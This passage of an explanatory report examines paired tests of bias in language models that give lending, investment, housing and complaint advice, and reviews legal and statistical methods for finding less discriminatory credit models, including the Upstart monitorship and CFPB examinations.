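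Results also depend on the answer format. Interest rates revealed gaps in models that approved nearly everyone, but Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask for a rate. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both their study and Cook and Kazinnik's, showed no approval gap when names signalled race, but its interest rates were about 5 basis points higher for Black applicants when the prompt stated race and about 4 higher for Howard graduates. In earlier research on charitable aid, models that favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in lending, but they found that being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference they measured. A lender that asks a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the order.

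Claude 2.0 and all the models tested by Bowen and colleagues and by Cook and Kazinnik are now obsolete. Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 also have successors, but a lender that downloaded one could still be running it. The older studies' methods are still useful, but their figures are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

### Bias before the decision

A model that approves both members of every pair could still treat them differently while preparing their files. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models on processing mortgage applications, which includes checking where the applicant's money came from. The researchers added deposits from people with English or non-English names to a bank statement and asked the models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged deposits from people with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names in all 120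 cases.

The models had only a name to judge by, and the question encouraged guessing because any deposit "could" be foreign. But a lender's real instructions could easily include the same question. An applicant whose relatives have Arabic names might then have to document an ordinary gift towards her down payment, while another applicant would not. Citibank's staff made similar demands because of Armenian surnames. A paired test that recorded only the final decision would miss the extra paperwork.

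## Paired tests of models that give advice

Most paired tests of advice from language models concern investing or choosing where to live, and hardly any concern borrowing. They are still relevant to credit advice because they involve a problem that tests of loan decisions avoid. Loan applicants all answer the same questions on a form, but people who want advice decide what to ask, so two groups can get different answers simply because they asked different things.

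Early tests avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the questions. In 2024 Haim, Salinas and Nyarko used 42 templates and changed only the name in each. According to Young and Matthews, the advice disadvantaged people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and Black women fared worst. Templates like these can show how a name affects a model's advice, but not how the advice varies with what people actually write.

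### Separating the question from the reply

Choukhmane and colleagues measured both in their study of saving and investing. They used GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when they ran the main analysis. Each person in their US survey had written three short prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year, and one asking how to invest.

The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from the age of 22. Each year, every person was assigned a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, with the figures changed to fit that person. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for each kind of investment, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly. Pay, job losses and investment returns were the same in every run, so any difference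 in the results came from the prompts and the replies.

When the simulation used only prompts written by women, people reached age 60 with $60,000 less on average than when it used only prompts written by men, a difference of 4.1%. They had saved almost the same amount, but on the model's advice they had put 2.9 percentage points less of their wealth into shares.

That gap could have arisen because women asked different questions or because GPT-5.2 answered women differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start, at random. A prompt written by a woman could therefore carry either label, and so could one written by a man. They then fitted this regression to the advice for people of working age:

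Y = βD × (a woman wrote the prompt) + βS × (the label says "woman") + δ + error

Y is the change the advice would make in one year to the share of a person's wealth held in broad stock funds. δ is an average for people of similar age, income and job status, so the regression compares people who are similar in those respects. βD is the effect of who wrote the prompt when the label stays the same, which economists would call the demand side. βS is the effect of the label when the rest of the prompt stays the same, which is the supply side.

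The estimate was −0.96 percentage points for βD and −0.54 for βS. Compared with a man's prompt labelled as a man's, the advised share in stock funds therefore changed as follows:

| | Label: "I am a man" | Label: "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | Starting point | 0.54 points lower |
| A woman wrote the prompt | 0.96 points lower | 1.50 points lower |

About two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from what women wrote and one-third from the label. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.15 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The two parts add up exactly to the gap because the regression assumes that the label has the same effect on everyone's prompts.

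Men more often wrote about stocks and investment strategies, while women more often wrote about debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions. For individual stocks, crypto and other concentrated bets, the whole gap came from the prompts, and the label made no difference. The advised saving rate showed no reliable gap, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

The researchers repeated the experiment with "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White". The label "I am Black" changed the share in stock funds by 0.03 points and "I am Asian" changed it by −0.16 points, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The share did change with what people wrote. Prompts written by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in stock funds than prompts written by white respondents, and prompts written by Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less.

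The 95% confidence interval for the Asian label runs from about −0.5 to 0.2 points, so the result does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the one for women. Choukhmane and colleagues also warn that developers train models to handle sentences such as "I am Black" carefully. Models may still react to names or to dialect, where other researchers have found prejudice that does not appear when models are asked about race directly.

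None of this is evidence about credit, because the simulated people could not borrow and the researchers say they left out credit management. Yet "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the prompts. People asked about their debts even when the survey invited them to ask about spending and investing, and the simulation could not score the advice they got about debt.

### What the split means for disparate treatment and disparate impact

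ECOA and the Fair Housing Act do not cover investment advice, so the split is useful here as a model for testing a lender's chatbot. The effect of the label corresponds to disparate treatment, because the chatbot answers the same question differently depending on the sex of the person asking. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may treat sex as a clue to how much risk people want, or may be repeating a stereotype. Neither explanation would help a lender's defence, because a creditor may not base its treatment of a woman on averages for women, even accurate ones.

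The effect of the writer looks more like disparate impact. The model neutrally answers the question it receives, but one group ends up with different advice. Whether that difference is justified depends on why the questions differ. A woman who asks about certificates of deposit because she needs the money next year should hear about certificates of deposit. If she asks about them because nobody has ever explained stock funds to her, a literal answer won't tell her about stock funds either.

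The same problem could be more costly in credit. Suppose one borrower asks, "What's the cheapest way to pay for a $500 car repair?" and another asks, "Which payday lender is quickest?" Both borrowers may need the same thing, but a chatbot that answers literally will give the second a list of payday lenders. If one racial group asks the second question more often, the chatbot produces a racial gap in borrowing costs even though its answers don't depend on the borrower's race. A complainant could propose that the chatbot mention cheaper options to everyone.

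A matched-pair test would find only the 0.54-point label effect, because both halves of a pair contain the same question. A comparison of real users would find the 0.96 points but only part of the label effect, because most people don't state their sex when they ask about money.

The regression also does not fully separate the two effects. A model may infer from a prompt's wording that a woman wrote it, and that inference may affect its answer even when the prompt is labeled "man". Some of the 0.96 points could therefore be disparate treatment by proxy rather than a response to what women wanted to know.

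The way people ask also varied with traits the law does not protect. Prompts by people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60. Prompts by people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 (5.7%) less, almost entirely because they were advised to save less. If such people are more common in a protected group, advice that depends on how well someone asks a question will disadvantage that group.

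### What models assume when people say little

The effect of a label seems to depend on how much other information the prompt contains. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds. The gap appeared across companies, model generations and levels of complexity, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one product. It shrank when the prompt included more information about the investor, but it did not disappear.

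A third study, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), described clients in more detail. It tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented investors. Each prompt gave nine facts, including risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, and asked the model to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Each model answered every prompt five times. The choices depended mainly on the financial facts, above all risk tolerance and time horizon. The client's sex influenced only Claude's choices. Ethnicity had no detectable influence on GPT 5.5 or Claude, but Gemini chose slightly more cautious portfolios for non-white clients.

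These results are compatible. A model given a client's risk tolerance has less need to infer it from the client's sex. The answer format probably matters too, since a shift of 1.8 points would rarely move someone from the 60% portfolio to the 30% one.

Age and marital status influenced all three models. That may be reasonable for investments, because people with dependants and people near retirement can take less risk. But ECOA protects marital status, so the same pattern in a lender's chatbot would be a legal problem. People designing a credit test therefore can't simply reuse the list of acceptable factors from investment research.

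A model's estimates of people's wealth can differ even more than its advice. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), GPT-4o advised invented Indians who differed in sex, age, education, employment, caste or home district. The profiles contained no financial figures. GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings, give advice, and then estimate the same amounts afterwards. The dataset contains 31,734 replies.

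In the profiles that did not mention caste or district, GPT-4o credited men with 60.1% more resources than women before the advice and 46.8% more after it. The published averages show the same narrowing. Men go from about 277,000 rupees to 369,000 and women from 187,000 to 267,000, so men gain some 15% more in rupees, but women gain more in proportion to what they had. Most of the headline gap therefore reflects GPT-4o's assumptions about Indian men and women rather than the quality of its advice.

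The pattern was similar for caste. After the advice, profiles labelled as Scheduled Caste, the official term for the groups once called untouchable, had about 38% less wealth than profiles in the General category, which has no official disadvantaged status. Profiles that did not mention caste were the richest.

Mahajan reports that naming the person's district cut the gap between men and women after advice to 7.9%, but the published averages for those profiles still put men about 47% ahead. The reported reduction needs checking before anyone relies on it.

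A model's assumptions about wealth can affect its credit advice when people leave out financial details. If the Houston borrower asks about a mortgage without mentioning her $14,000 in savings, the model has to estimate her wealth, and a model that gives lower estimates for women will suggest a cheaper home or a longer wait. GPT-4o's state-level estimates had a correlation of more than 0.8 with economic output per person, but an estimate that is accurate on average for a group can still be wrong for the person asking.

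### Models as judges of bias

Mahajan also reports differences in the wording of the advice. GPT-4o more often steered women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, and men towards investing and starting a business. The conclusions about tone depend partly on a language model's judgments of whether replies were biased. The financial estimates do not depend on those judgments, since they came directly from GPT-4o.

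People reviewed the judge's assessments, which helps, but a judge that can see which reply was for a woman may still be biased. A model can also pass a test on obvious cases and still be unreliable on subtle ones, and most bias in the tone of advice is subtle. Priest asked two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, to find rewritten complaints in which an important fact had changed. Both caught at least 98% of the large changes he planted as a check, but on the ordinary rewrites, one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, and they agreed on which ones only slightly more often than chance.

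Mahajan also compared the wording by measuring how much vocabulary the paired replies shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replies to men and women scored 0.44 on average. Even a score this low could reflect ordinary variation between replies to an identical prompt, so it means little without a noise floor from reruns.

### Steering in home search

In 2024, Liu and colleagues carried out the first large test of steering by a language model. They sent GPT-4 roughly 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in ten large US cities, according to *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026). GPT-4 tended to direct Black and white people to neighbourhoods where their own group was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. When people gave no race, its suggestions were closest to those it gave white people. It also directed people who pay rent with government vouchers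 to areas with fewer opportunities.

Samad and colleagues extended the test to seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. Newer models have since replaced all seven, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers kept the prompts with and without the buyer's preferences and added a third that also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before choosing. They checked whether each model, in each city, recommended zip codes more often when more of the buyer's group lived there.

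Counting the study's statistically significant results by direction complicates the finding that preferences usually led more models to steer buyers. Each cell in this table covers up to 28 tests, one for each model in each city, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results per cell:

| Buyer | Race only | Race and preferences | Race, preferences and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
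| Black | 6 towards own group | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards |

Adding preferences raised the total from 18 to 25, but the number of results towards the buyer's own group stayed at 17. The increase came from steering buyers away from their own group, mostly for Hispanic buyers. One possible reason is that models associate preferences such as good schools and safety with whiter areas and send everyone there. In Houston, the third prompt moved Black and Hispanic buyers towards zip codes with more white residents too. If a model sends all buyers with the same preferences to the same places, it is not treating them differently, although it may still reinforce segregation. The correlations don't show whether this is happening, because the researchers calculated them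 separately for each group. Comparing each buyer's zip codes directly with those for a buyer of unstated race would show whether it is.

The clearest sign of different treatment was in the recommendations for families in Chicago who wanted a quiet area that felt safe and had parks and good schools. GPT-4o and Claude recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side to Black families, and many of these zip codes scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. For white and Hispanic families with the same preferences, they recommended mainly the North Side, where scores were generally higher.

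Buyers who asked for a three-bedroom home within budget and a 30-minute commute saw little steering outside Houston, so extra information does not always have the same effect. Unlike a wish for "community", a budget or a stated tolerance for risk narrows the range of sensible answers. Questions about credit contain both kinds of detail. For example, "My score is 660" leaves less room for interpretation than "I want something I'll feel comfortable with".

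Lo tested models that had almost no freedom in what they could suggest. For each of 150 invented renters in New York, three models (Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) chose from the same 120 real listings with known rents, sizes and travel times. Of 48 planned comparisons between identities, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, renters who mentioned a housing voucher got slightly better suggestions from Claude. A further 105 comparisons of the chosen neighbourhoods also found no significant differences. The models were newer than those Samad and colleagues tested, but Lo warns that the result does not extend to open-ended questions, where the model has to come up with the places itself.

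The models treated renters equally but often gave them poor advice. In 39% of cases, they recommended a flat even though the same list contained one that was cheaper, closer and no smaller. The better flat typically cost $900 a month less. The models followed renters' limits on price and commute almost perfectly, but they missed the best options more often as the list grew longer.

Both designs have a counterpart in credit. A comparison site's chatbot picks from a fixed list of offers, much as the models did for Lo, while a general assistant names lenders and products from memory. An operator learns little about the second kind by testing the first.

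### The same complaint in different words

Priest tested how models handle complaints about financial companies, a task closer to a lender's daily work. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote 1,000 real US complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, two levels of education, three social classes and three kinds of area. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a correction without payment, or money.

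Each system awarded money at similar rates for older and younger styles, more and less educated styles, and richer and poorer styles. The largest gap was 0.47 percentage points, in favour of college-educated styles, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.95.

Decisions on individual complaints were less stable. Given two versions of the same complaint, the systems gave money for only one of them in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. For nearly 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini gave money in some of the 36 styles but not in others. The gaps between groups can still be small because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the net measure for human testers.

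Some of this instability is random variation between runs. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again on a later day, it chose a different one of the three outcomes 2.8% of the time. Facts changed in rewriting explain little of the instability, because decisions were almost as unstable among rewrites that had passed an accuracy check. The models did respond to the content of the complaints. Changing facts that ought to matter, such as whether the bank had made a documented error, had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest difference between styles.

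Unstable decisions are not discrimination if they affect every group equally, though a customer who loses a refund because of her phrasing has been treated arbitrarily. The small gaps do not show that these systems are neutral about race, because Priest did not test race, sex, dialect or non-native English. Models also generated all the writing styles, so real customers' writing could have larger or smaller effects.

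### Rewriting everyone's message in one style

If style causes the gaps, one remedy is to remove it. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, neutral and polite language, with events in order, before any system decided them. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles fell by 94%, and its gap between higher and lower social class by 87%. Its response to important facts hardly changed.

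The remedy looks less complete when measured by payments. The education gap in the payment rate fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the class gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42. Priest repeated the comparison on 100 complaints, but the sample was too small to confirm an improvement.

Rewriting the complaints failed in two ways. Jev had slightly favoured older and more educated styles, but after the rewriting it favoured younger and less educated ones by almost as much. Individual decisions didn't become more stable either, probably because a rewrite is just another wording of the same complaint. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking a majority vote only reduced disagreement in GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be chance, and it tripled the cost.

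The rewriting model could also distort the complaints. At least one of the two checking models flagged 6.5% of the standardised complaints for a change to an important fact. The new versions were also less emotional, so a company could miss distress that signals a customer is vulnerable. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for any human review.

The method suits decisions better than advice. Good advice can depend on some of the information the method removes, since a borrower who writes simply or sounds confused may need a simpler explanation. The method also can only reduce differences in how a model responds to style, so correcting the grammar in a request for the quickest payday lender leaves the request itself unchanged.

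### The missing test of credit advice

No published paired test appears to examine the advice language models give consumers about loans, credit cards or payday credit. *MortarBench* comes closest, but it tests how models process mortgage applications, not what they tell borrowers. The studies of investing, housing and complaints contain most of the parts such a test would need.

A paired test should begin with questions from real people. A survey could ask people to write to a chatbot about three situations: buying a first home, choosing a credit card, and finding $500 by Friday for a car repair. It should include plenty of people with poor credit or little savings, because they have the most to lose from bad advice. The survey would record race, sex, age, income and credit score separately, as Choukhmane and colleagues did for most of these characteristics.

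The testers would then add signals of race or sex at random, using names, jobs and ways of writing as well as labels. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) found that GPT-4 gave less risky financial advice when the prompt mentioned a stereotypically female profession rather than a stereotypically male one. People naturally mention their jobs when they ask about loans, as the Houston home care worker might. A job also suggests an income, so the prompt has to state the income too.

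Some pairs of prompts should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models compared two otherwise identical applications, they declared a tie whether the difference was race or a hobby. Such a tie may show only that the model detected the duplicate, so each version should go in a separate session.

To measure outcomes, the testers could adapt Lo's method and give the model a list of real products with known costs. A recommendation is clearly bad if another loan on the list is cheaper, arrives as quickly, lasts as long and is open to the same borrower. This avoids arguments about what each borrower should want. A second version without the list would show which products the model names, whether it mentions a payday lender, and whether it suggests asking the garage for a payment plan. People who can't see the racial signal should score a sample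 of the replies by hand.

The same regression can then separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the signal. Measuring the writer's effect takes a much larger sample because it compares different people. If about half of all replies recommend a cheap loan, detecting a gap of five percentage points between two groups takes roughly 1,570 writers in each. Running those writers' 3,140 prompts under both signals would be enough to detect a difference of less than two points, given the mismatch rate of the 500 mortgage pairs discussed earlier. Paying thousands of people to write questions costs far more than running the prompts, which may be one reason researchers have mostly tested labels and names.

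## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a test finds a gap between groups, the next question is whether the lender has a less discriminatory alternative. Most search methods were designed for statistical models that make loan decisions. A lender can adapt them to a chatbot but must first define good advice.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 people in group A and 70 in group B would repay. Two models each approve 140 people, 10 of whom default (the figures are invented):

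| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused, group A | 4 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Good applicants refused, group B | 16 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Defaulters approved, group B | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Total approved, group A | 83 | 74 |
| Total approved, group B | 57 | 66 |

The lender earns the same from both models, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.69 for Model 1 and 0.89 for Model 2. The models make the same number of mistakes, but about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

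*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiplicity arises because developers make many choices that hardly affect accuracy. They decide which variables to include, how to fill in missing data and which training settings to use, and each combination produces a slightly different model. If developers keep the most accurate one without measuring the gap, they will find Model 2 only by luck.

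If the lender switched to Model 2, it would refuse six more good applicants from group A. A more accurate model could help both groups, because it would make fewer mistakes in total.

### How lenders search

The most common method is to drop one variable, retrain the model, check whether the gap shrinks, and repeat with the next variable. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and consultants, and most of those who described a search relied mainly on this method. It works well when one variable is a proxy, like the type of phone in the earlier example. But in a large model, other variables often carry the same information as the dropped one, and one engineer said the method "doesn't work anymore".

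Reweighting changes how much each past loan counts in training. In the phone example, 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted. If the lender counts each default in group A 1.5 times and each default in group B 0.75 times, and slightly adjusts the weights of the repaid loans, both groups have a weighted default rate of 15%. The phone then no longer helps predict default, while savings, which matter within each group, keep most of their predictive value.

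A lender can also add a fairness term to training. Training normally looks for the model settings θ that minimise the prediction error L(θ). With a fairness term, it minimises

L(θ) + k × D(θ)

where D(θ) is the gap between groups and k is the importance the lender gives to it. Suppose one model has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.155 and a gap of 0.10. If k is 0.01, the totals are 0.152 and 0.156, so training prefers the first model. If k is 0.1, they are 0.170 and 0.165, so it prefers the second. By trying several values of k, the lender gets a range of models from the most accurate to the most equal.

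Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts each applicant's group from the first model's scores. The first model is trained to minimise L(θ) − k × A(θ), where L(θ) is its error in predicting repayment, A(θ) is the adversary's error, and k is the weight given to the adversary's error. This trains the first model to predict repayment with scores that reveal as little as possible about the group. One of the engineers Black and colleagues interviewed had found this far more effective than dropping variables.

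Fairness terms and adversarial training both use applicants' race, or an estimate of it, during training. Lenders' lawyers often consider that too risky. Some lenders instead train thousands of candidate models without group data, keep those within 1% or 2% of the best performance, and then choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing whole families of models first, which takes less work than adjusting the settings within one family.

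### Proving that no better model exists

A lender that tries 1,000 models and finds no improvement has not shown that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can prove it for one class of models. If f₀ is the lender's current model, the method looks for the model f that solves this problem:

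minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε₂

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good applicants that the model refuses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters that it approves. The two ε terms are the small increases in error, if any, that the lender will accept. Capping both rates protects profits better than capping total mistakes, because one default can cancel the earnings from several good loans. Model 2 satisfies both caps with no increase, since both models refuse 20 of 150 good applicants and approve 10 of 50 would-be defaulters.

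The method covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and approve anyone above a cut-off. An optimisation program tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap for any linear classifier. When the two are equal, this proves that no linear classifier has a smaller gap. An auditor needs data on applicants and the current model's error rates, but not the model itself.

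Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of current model and three sets of market conditions. In every audit, they found a new model with a smaller gap between groups, and in 14 they proved that the gap was the smallest possible. In one audit, the gap in wrongful refusals between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. On fresh data, 15 of the 18 new models still had smaller gaps than the current models.

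The error rates carried over less well to fresh data. In all 12 audits that used credit data, the new model approved a larger share of defaulters in the fresh data than the current model did, despite the cap. One new model, from a dataset of only 1,000 applicants, refused no good applicants in the sample the researchers used to build it but refused 21% of those in the fresh sample. The proof covers only the applicants in the sample and only linear classifiers that use the same variables, so a lender could not rely on it to show that no alternative of any kind exists.

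### Limits on the search

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that the search has two limits and argue that neither gives lenders much of an excuse.

The first limit applies to very accurate models. In the example, a perfect model would approve 80 people in group A and 70 in group B, a gap of 10 points. Suppose the lender earns one unit of profit on a repaid loan and loses three on a default. The perfect model earns 150 units. The cheapest way to equalise approvals is to refuse 10 good applicants from group A, which leaves 140. The researchers prove that if a model earns 140 or less, some other set of decisions about the same people would earn at least as much with no gap. A model that earns more than 140 has no such alternative. Models 1 and 2 earn only 130 − 3 × 10 = 100.

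Their general formula defines a model's usefulness U as the share of good applicants it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves. The dividing line is

U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with r₁ the higher. The lender's profits in the example correspond to λ = 1, so U* = 1 − (100 ÷ 150) × 0.1 = 0.933, or 140 out of 150. Real credit models make far more mistakes than that, so the researchers call the limit weak.

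But the result only shows that better decisions were possible with hindsight, not that any model could have made them from applicants' forms. Black, Koepke and colleagues may therefore go too far when they say that multiplicity in many cases guarantees a less discriminatory model, although they accept that a large improvement is not certain.

The second limit is computing time. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Laufer and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method could also solve the famously hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. But they also show that a fast method can get as close to the best answer as the lender likes. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a lender can't defend itself by saying the perfect answer was too hard to compute. The proof for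 the fast method assumes that the lender knows each kind of applicant's true chance of repaying, which no real lender does.

Overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of one sample and fails on new people, is a more serious problem. The researchers give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that an alternative should count only if people can reasonably expect it to work on future applicants, and that no formula can settle this for a court.

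They also tested a simple search in which they retrained a model 100 times on random samples of the same data, chose the version with the smallest gap on a second sample, and measured that version's gap on a third. On a large dataset about income, the gap was about 1 percentage point smaller than the average version's for one type of model and 4.5 points smaller for another. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, they found no reliable improvement.

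Even on the large dataset, the first type of search picked the candidate that did best on the third sample in only 37% of trials. An honest lender will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so the rejection is poor evidence of bad faith.

### The case for a duty to search

US courts and agencies usually expect the complainant to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues (2024) argue that lenders should have to search for one before they use a model. Complainants rarely have the data or the model, while developers already train many candidates and could measure the gap in outcomes between groups for each. A lender also can't convincingly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap.

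A duty to search for a less discriminatory alternative has some precedent. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early employment case, an appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Supreme Court later described finding an alternative as the complainant's task, and HUD's 2013 rule did the same for housing. In credit, the proposed duty depended partly on the CFPB, which now rejects disparate impact under ECOA, so the duty would matter mainly for home loans and under state law.

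Lenders may object to the cost. Under the proposal, the search need only be reasonable, with more effort when the gap is larger. Measuring the gap in tests that developers already run is cheap, but collecting new data may not be. The court in *Lorillard* said that some extra administrative cost did not excuse discrimination, but other courts have rejected expensive alternatives.

How much accuracy a lender should give up is harder to settle. The proposal requires equal accuracy, although regulators have sometimes accepted "comparable" performance. Developers often measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Black and colleagues interviewed one person who had heard developers object to a change of 0.000001 in AUC, and another who pointed out that lenders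 may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. This practice makes it hard to believe that tiny losses matter, though it does not prove that lenders should accept a loss of 2.5% or 5% from the start.

The interviews also show that worries about disparate treatment can obstruct a search. Many lenders keep group data away from the people who build models. One engineer described developers who had to change a model but could not see the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender let developers run an automatic bias check but limited the number of runs to keep them from working out the group data from the results.

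Black and colleagues reply that a lender can use race to compare finished models without deciding anyone's application by race. They distinguish this from the affirmative action in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), where race could tip the decision on an individual student. The distinction is persuasive when a lender chooses among models trained without race, but weaker when training includes a fairness term, because race then affects the weight of every variable.

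The 2026 version of Regulation B creates another risk because it forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies to advantage a group. Someone could argue that a lender broke this rule by swapping one variable for another to raise Black approvals. The lender would have a stronger defense if the new variable predicted repayment equally well and the lender applied the same criteria to everyone, but the question appears unsettled.

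### What happened at Upstart

In December 2020 the online lender Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its lending model, which used data on applicants' education. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports. The firm found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants.

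The monitor, Relman Colfax, then tried different combinations of variables and training settings, and found what it considered a viable alternative. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so in 2022 the monitor recommended that the company apply the method to its newer models instead.

Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations of the monitor, Relman Colfax, but rejected its test of equal performance. Any measurement of a model's performance has a margin of error, and the monitor treated an alternative as equally good if its score fell within the current model's margin. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The monitor was not persuaded, but acknowledged that a court might require the measured scores to be equal. It warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative.

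The monitor's test can pass an alternative that is reliably worse than the current model. Suppose the current model scores 74, with a margin of error from 73 to 75, and an alternative scores 73.2. The alternative passes because its score is within the margin, but comparing the two models on the same borrowers could show that it is reliably worse. A smaller sample would also widen the margin and allow a bigger loss in performance. Requiring equal scores treats a difference of 0.01 as meaningful even if it would vanish in next month's data. A better method is to agree on the largest acceptable loss beforehand, preferably in dollars, and then compare the models directly.

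Upstart has continued to search in its own way. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents adversarial training as its approach to finding alternatives.

### What the CFPB's examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at unnamed credit card lenders, and traced part of the disparities to the lenders' credit models. The examiners then searched for alternative models themselves, using free, publicly available software and keeping the lenders' algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models, they found possible alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparity meaningfully with comparable accuracy.

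Some car lenders used models with more than 1,000 variables. They kept any variable that seemed to add accuracy, without checking how much it added, even when their own analysis suggested it predicted a protected characteristic. The CFPB told both kinds of lender to search for alternatives and to document their business needs and their reasons for choosing a model.

These findings are good evidence that lenders had missed alternatives that were fairly easy to find, because the examiners used ordinary tools. But the CFPB published no figures for accuracy or disparity, so outsiders cannot judge what "comparable" meant. The timing also limited the findings' influence. A speaker on a podcast by the law firm Troutman noted that the CFPB released them on the last Friday before the change of administration. According to Black and colleagues, the new leadership then stopped bringing bias cases based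 only on statistics.

### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives the figures that the CFPB left out, but for a different lender. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It compared outcomes for a marginalised group, defined by ethnicity and social position, with those for other applicants.

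A simple statistical model had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, although it used no sensitive data. Among applicants who would have repaid, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was only 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial training raised the ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765.

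Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. Whether a lender would agree depends on its current model. For a lender using the simple model, the adversarially trained one is both more accurate and less unequal, so it is a less discriminatory alternative by any standard. For a lender using the neural network, switching to the adversarially trained model would lower AUC by 2.7 points, which many of the lenders in the interviews would refuse to accept. These results also come from a single lender and may not hold elsewhere.

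### Candidates for an advising chatbot

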